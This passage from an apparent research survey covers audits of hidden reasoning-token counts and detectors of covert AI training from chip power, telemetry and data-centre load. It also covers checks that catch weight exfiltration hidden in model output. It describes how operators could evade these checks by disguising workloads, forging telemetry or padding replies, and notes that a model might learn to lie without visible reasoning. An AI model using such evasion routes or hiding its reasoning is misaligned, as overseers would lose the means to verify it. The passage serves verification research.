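PALACE's errors on single questions partly cancel out in the total, so it is better suited to checking a month's bill than a single request. This is a problem for lie detection, because judging whether one answer took unusually long requires the same kind of estimate for a single request. A detector with a tolerance of 33% would miss Gemma's lies, which were only about 11% longer than its truths. GPT-OSS's lies would typically exceed that tolerance, but in three of the four subjects, more than a third of the estimates for genuine reasoning were also off by more than 33% in either direction.

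Both audits rely on the provider, which produces CoIn's fingerprints and has released the examples of reasoning that PALACE learns from. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a dishonest provider can greatly overstate the amount of its hidden reasoning and still pass such audits, because it controls the evidence they examine.

Response time is the one measurement a customer has that doesn't come from the provider's records. For example, if a service normally generated 50 tokens a second, a report of 2,000 reasoning tokens after a ten-second wait couldn't be right. But speed varies with server load and with how predictable the text is, so this check would catch only large discrepancies. A provider could also delay its replies to match the token counts it reports.

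### A meter outside the provider's control

Hoque and colleagues conclude that a trustworthy token count has to come from something the provider can't alter. They suggest a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or change. A small program inside it would count the tokens and sign a receipt tying the count to one request, so the customer wouldn't have to rely on the provider's record.

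This would be enough for text that the customer can see, where the remaining dispute is how the text was divided into tokens. The same sentence can be split in more than one way, and the meter would record the split that the model used. But this isn't enough for hidden reasoning, because the meter can show how many tokens passed through it but not that the model wrote them while answering the question.

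To close that gap, the evidence would have to cover the model's computation as well as the count. The provider could run the model itself on trusted hardware that certifies which program it executed, or supply a cryptographic proof, which lets an outsider check that a computation was carried out correctly without repeating it. A trusted third party could also run the request again. Hoque and colleagues discuss these possible defences but did not build them, and they leave open how much the methods would cost at the scale of a commercial service. With trusted hardware, customers would still have to trust the companies that make it.

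A certified count would settle a billing dispute, but it would be a reliable sign of lying only if the model continued to reason at greater length when it lied. Morales and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn to control the length of its reasoning, or to lie without writing any. Even an accurate count would then not indicate whether the answer was truthful.

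## Power and telemetry measurements as checks on declared work

A law or treaty might limit the training of large models but let companies keep serving the ones they already have. To enforce such a rule, a verifier would need to know whether an operator's chips are training a model or serving one. The operator's own report is weak evidence for the same reason that a provider's own count of reasoning tokens is. In 2026 several groups therefore tested whether a verifier could tell training from serving by measuring power draw and other by-products of the computation, which a co-tenant can also use to spy on another customer.

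*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gave an early statement of the idea. It describes a verifier, such as a regulator or a foreign government, and a "prover", the operator that has to show it is following the rules. The prover may gain by breaking the rules, but will do so only if it can still appear to comply. In Shavit's scheme, which does not use power measurements, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would occasionally save a copy of the weights in its memory, and inspectors would later check these copies against the operator's training records. This requires trustworthy firmware, but manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. A verifier can add a power meter to existing hardware, and the meter's readings don't pass through the operator's software.

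### What training adds

A model that serves users runs only forward passes, in which it processes tokens and predicts the next one. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change to improve the predictions, and an update, which changes the weights. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, put the backward pass at about twice the computation of the forward pass. For the same number of tokens, then,

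computation for training ≈ 1 forward pass + 2 for the backward pass = 3 forward passes

This ratio doesn't identify training by itself, because a chip that processes three times as many tokens for users does about as much work as one used for training. The ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic isn't enough either. Rahman and Tajdari measured it in 286 configurations that involved no training, and 101 fell within the range typical of training.

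Changes in current over time are more informative. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the weight update makes training particularly easy to recognise. They expect memory speed to limit this phase, so the chip does less arithmetic and draws less current than during the forward and backward passes. A chip in training therefore shows a brief dip in current each time the model updates its weights, while a chip serving a model has no weight update phase.

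### Detectors that learn from examples of training

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200, a graphics chip for data centres, and recorded 930 five-second traces of its current. For each of 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, they recorded ten traces during serving and ten during each of three forms of training. The other 250 traces came from programs unrelated to AI and from the idle chip.

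The classifier uses 30 statistics that describe the rhythm and frequencies of the current but not its absolute strength. It first separates AI work from other work, then training from serving. On models that were not in its training data, it classified traces with 97% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.955, averaged over the three classes. Training made up 55% of the traces, so labeling every trace "training" would have been 55% accurate.

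The equipment doesn't need to be very fast. The probe took about ten million readings a second, but accuracy was still about 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only 38,000 a second.

The task was easier than a real inspection would be. Each trace contained one kind of work running in a loop, and every training trace included at least one complete update. The "serving" traces covered only prompt processing, not the token-by-token generation that takes up much of a chatbot service's time. The programs unrelated to AI were mostly short routines, such as sorting numbers or multiplying matrices. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a busy chatbot service or a climate simulation.

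Rahman and Tajdari's study, published in June, used only telemetry, the readings from a chip's own sensors, and no probe. They recorded nine readings once a second, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. They made 1,404 recordings on nine types of NVIDIA chip, in machines with up to eight chips. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate at deciding whether a 30-second window contained training. When they trained it on eight types of chip and tested it on the ninth, it was at least 99% accurate on work that nobody had tried to disguise.

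Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others. 97% of its flags were correct, but more than half of the recordings were of training. With the same error rates, about 40% of flags would be correct if one window in 50 were training, and about 3% if one in 1,000 were.

Unlike an external probe, telemetry also relies on software that the operator controls. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the operator could therefore invent the values or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari accept this and say their result holds only if the hardware protects the readings from tampering. They also compared the sensors with a meter at the wall socket of a desktop computer. In ordinary use, each extra watt the chip reported corresponded to about 0.97 extra watts at the wall. A verifier with an external meter could therefore probably catch crude forgeries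 of the power reading, but not of the other eight readings.

### A detector that learns only the permitted work

A classifier needs examples of forbidden work, and an operator might find a form of it that the examples don't cover. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) tests a detector that needs no examples of forbidden work such as training. The operator declares what the chip will do, the verifier records the chip doing it, and the detector flags anything that looks different from that recording.

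Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 GPU running a language model with 168 million parameters. The permitted activities were reading prompts, writing replies and sitting idle. The detector, an isolation forest, repeatedly splits the statistics of the permitted recordings at random, and gives a high score to a new recording that only a few splits separate from the rest. It scored five-second windows of current, starting a new window every second, and raised an alarm when it had flagged three of five consecutive windows, so that a single flagged window would not trigger an inspection.

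On the test day, Kimpson placed 192 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, inside periods of declared serving. The recording cut four of them short. The detector caught all of the other 188, though an alarm was already on when 47 of them began. The median delay for the remaining 141 was 3.0 seconds.

The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The detector raised no false alarm during permitted serving, but this part of the test lasted only 0.475 hours, or less than half an hour. When an event doesn't occur at all during a test, the usual 95% upper limit on its rate is

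highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / length of test = 3 / 0.475 hours ≈ 6.3 an hour

The data are therefore consistent with up to 150 false alarms a day on one busy chip. Even at the observed rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours, a site with 1,000 chips would produce about 2,700 a day.

An alarm here indicates undeclared work, which need not be training. Kimpson's detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the chip ran undeclared programs unrelated to AI, which is correct under the scheme. It also flagged a run that went through every step of training but discarded each update, so the model learned nothing. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to an investigation but doesn't prove a violation.

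### How the designs compare

| | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson | Rahman and Tajdari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Current, from an external probe | Current, from an external probe | Nine readings from the chip's own sensors |
| Hardware | One H200 | One H200 | Nine types of chip, up to eight chips at once |
| Largest model trained | 21 billion parameters | 168 million parameters | 70 billion parameters |
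| Detector learns from | Training, serving and other work | Permitted work only | Training, serving and other work |
| Main result | 97% accuracy | 188 of 188 episodes detected | 98.2% accuracy |
| Meaning of an alarm | Training | Undeclared work | Training |

The results in the table measure different things, but Kimpson also tested a classifier like Gargiulo and Kulp's on the same recordings as the new detector. Both caught all 188 episodes. During the half hour of permitted serving, the classifier raised three false alarms and the new detector raised none, a difference too small to mean much. The test was favourable to the classifier because it had been trained on data from the same chip.

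Classifiers trained on another data set did worse. Kimpson ran two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on the new recordings. One version labelled every recording of prompt reading as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time, but completely missed one run of hidden training. The two studies used different recording equipment and models of very different sizes, so this isn't a fair comparison. Still, it suggests that a verifier couldn't rely on a classifier developed in a laboratory without first testing it on the operator's permitted work.

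Detection rates fell for some disguised workloads, to below half in Rahman and Tajdari's worst case. Kimpson's detector also failed when the reference recordings were unsound. Disguising workloads slowed training by 28% to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests.

Kimpson's detector may fail unnoticed, because one that no longer detects training can raise as few alarms during permitted work as one that does. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier supervise the reference recordings and later run known training on the chip to confirm that the alarm still works. The recordings should also cover several days, because a detector that used a few minutes of serving from one day as its reference flagged 29% of the serving on other days, although the work was the same.

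The declaration must also cover every kind of work the operator runs. Kimpson's operator served one small model, but a commercial operator might serve dozens, under loads that change through the day, and the verifier would have to record each kind. Nobody has tested how much recording that would take or whether the detector could still distinguish training from so many permitted patterns.

Both external designs also require someone to attach the probe to a cable close to the chip and prevent the operator from tampering with it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that this would probably need continuous on-site monitoring.

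### From one chip to a data centre

Companies train the largest models on thousands of chips, and a verifier may not be able to put a probe on each. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies the use of a single meter on the power supply to a whole facility. Chips that train a model together repeatedly stop calculating to exchange results. In the paper's simulation, this cycle repeats about once a second, and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. Because all the chips pause together, the facility's total power rises and falls at regular intervals. Serving a model usually doesn't produce this pattern, because user requests arrive irregularly.

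The pace of the beat drifts as chips overheat or parts of the network slow down. A simple test for one fixed frequency detected 98% of training runs when the pace was steady, but only 23% when it drifted by a moderate amount. The researchers instead borrowed a method from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. It divides the recording into short overlapping pieces, measures the strength of each frequency in each piece, and looks for the path through them with the highest score:

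score of a path = average strength along the path − penalty for changes of frequency

A real beat changes pace slowly, so it can score high with little penalty. Random fluctuations can be strong for a moment, but they rarely line up along a smooth path. With this method, Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of simulated data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

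A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about three false alarms daily. To monitor a site for longer, the researchers combine the windows. For each one they calculate p, the share of training-free windows that score at least as high, and convert it into a factor:

factor = 1 / (2√p)

A window with a p of 0.01 gives a factor of 5, one with a p of 0.25 gives a factor of 1, and the least suspicious windows give about 0.5. The detector multiplies the factors together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Five windows in a row with a p of 0.01 would be enough, since 5⁵ = 3,125. When no training is taking place, the factors average 1. If the windows are also independent, the chance of a false alarm is at most one in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days without training, the detector raised three false alarms, which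 is compatible with that limit.

All of this evidence is simulated. Kimpson and colleagues based the training part of their simulation on published measurements, but they designed the serving part themselves and have not compared it with recordings from a real facility. The distinction between training and serving depends on both parts of the simulation. The detector also responds to any pattern that repeats at a steady rate in the right range, and some permitted work produces such a pattern, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight.

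*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported in April 2026 that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power draw. Several such figures now exist, but they come from single chips or simulations, so a verifier cannot use them to estimate how often a real data centre would trigger a false alarm.

### How much hidden work a power meter can miss

Many proposed rules depend on the amount of computation. The executive order on AI that was in force in the United States from 2023 to January 2025, for example, required companies to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A verifier might hope to calculate the number from the electricity bill. In October 2026 the same three researchers examined that hope in Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, and found that power alone is a poor guide. The relationship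 is

total energy = (number of operations × energy per operation) + overhead

A meter measures only total energy use, including overhead such as cooling and the power a chip draws when idle. The energy per operation depends on the precision of the numbers, the data and the chip's voltage. On an NVIDIA A100, it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of about 25. At a fixed precision, it still varied by a factor of two, from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. The same energy reading could therefore come from a few high-energy operations or many low-energy ones.

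Hidden work can fit into this uncertainty. The verifier has to accept any total that honest work could explain, so

hidden operations ≤ (highest energy that honest work could explain − energy used by the declared work and overhead) / energy per hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. Kimpson and colleagues express the hidden work as a share of what the machine could do at full speed, at the declared precision, over the whole period. A verifier who knows only the power draw and the declared precision can't rule out hidden work up to a limit that lies between 0.41 and 1.16 of that capacity. The lower figure comes from an experiment in which a run with hidden work used as much energy as an honest one. The upper figure comes from a calculation in which every uncertainty favours the operator at once, which may be impossible in practice. It can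 exceed 1 because a chip works faster at precisions below the declared one.

Other information narrows the range. If the verifier can repeat the declared work on its own hardware, the upper figure falls to 0.34. It falls to 0.059, or about 6% of capacity, with all the further restrictions the researchers considered, including assumptions about what kind of work the operator would want to hide. The improvement from repeating the work also depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, and the researchers say no method of verifying that speed is ready for use.

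This doesn't contradict the results from training detectors, because the calculation uses only total energy and ignores how a chip's energy use varies over time. A verifier could be almost certain that a chip had spent part of the day training and still be unable to say how much computation it had done. Enforcing a ban on all training requires knowing only whether training took place, but enforcing a limit on the size of a training run also requires knowing the amount of computation.

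### What the kind of work leaves open

A correct label of "training" or "serving" doesn't identify the model, its training data or its intended use. It also can't show what the model decided, such as whether it refused a request or gave an untruthful answer. The distinction may be too coarse even for treaties. The essay *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that it provides little information about whether an operator is complying with an agreement. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording a data centre's traffic with network taps and repeating a random sample of the work in an isolated facility. This would give the verifier much more detail than a power meter, but it would require recording the content of the work, which a power meter doesn't collect.

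Repeating the work can also check a model's output. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, test whether replies match what the declared model would have produced, to detect an intruder smuggling out its weights inside ordinary text. A model picks each token partly at random, but a trusted server given the same prompt and the same random numbers should nearly always pick the same ones. Tiny rounding differences between machines cause the exceptions, so the method checks whether each mismatch is small enough for rounding to explain. On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the largest tested, the check cut the capacity for hidden information to less than 0.5% of its usual level. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid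 detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that if a single suspicious token was enough to trigger an alarm, a rule that Rinberg and colleagues had not specified, nearly every stream of replies with no hidden data did so. Their own method multiplies evidence across replies, as the data-centre detector does across windows. It raised no false alarms in their tests on four models, but it missed some of the slower leaks.
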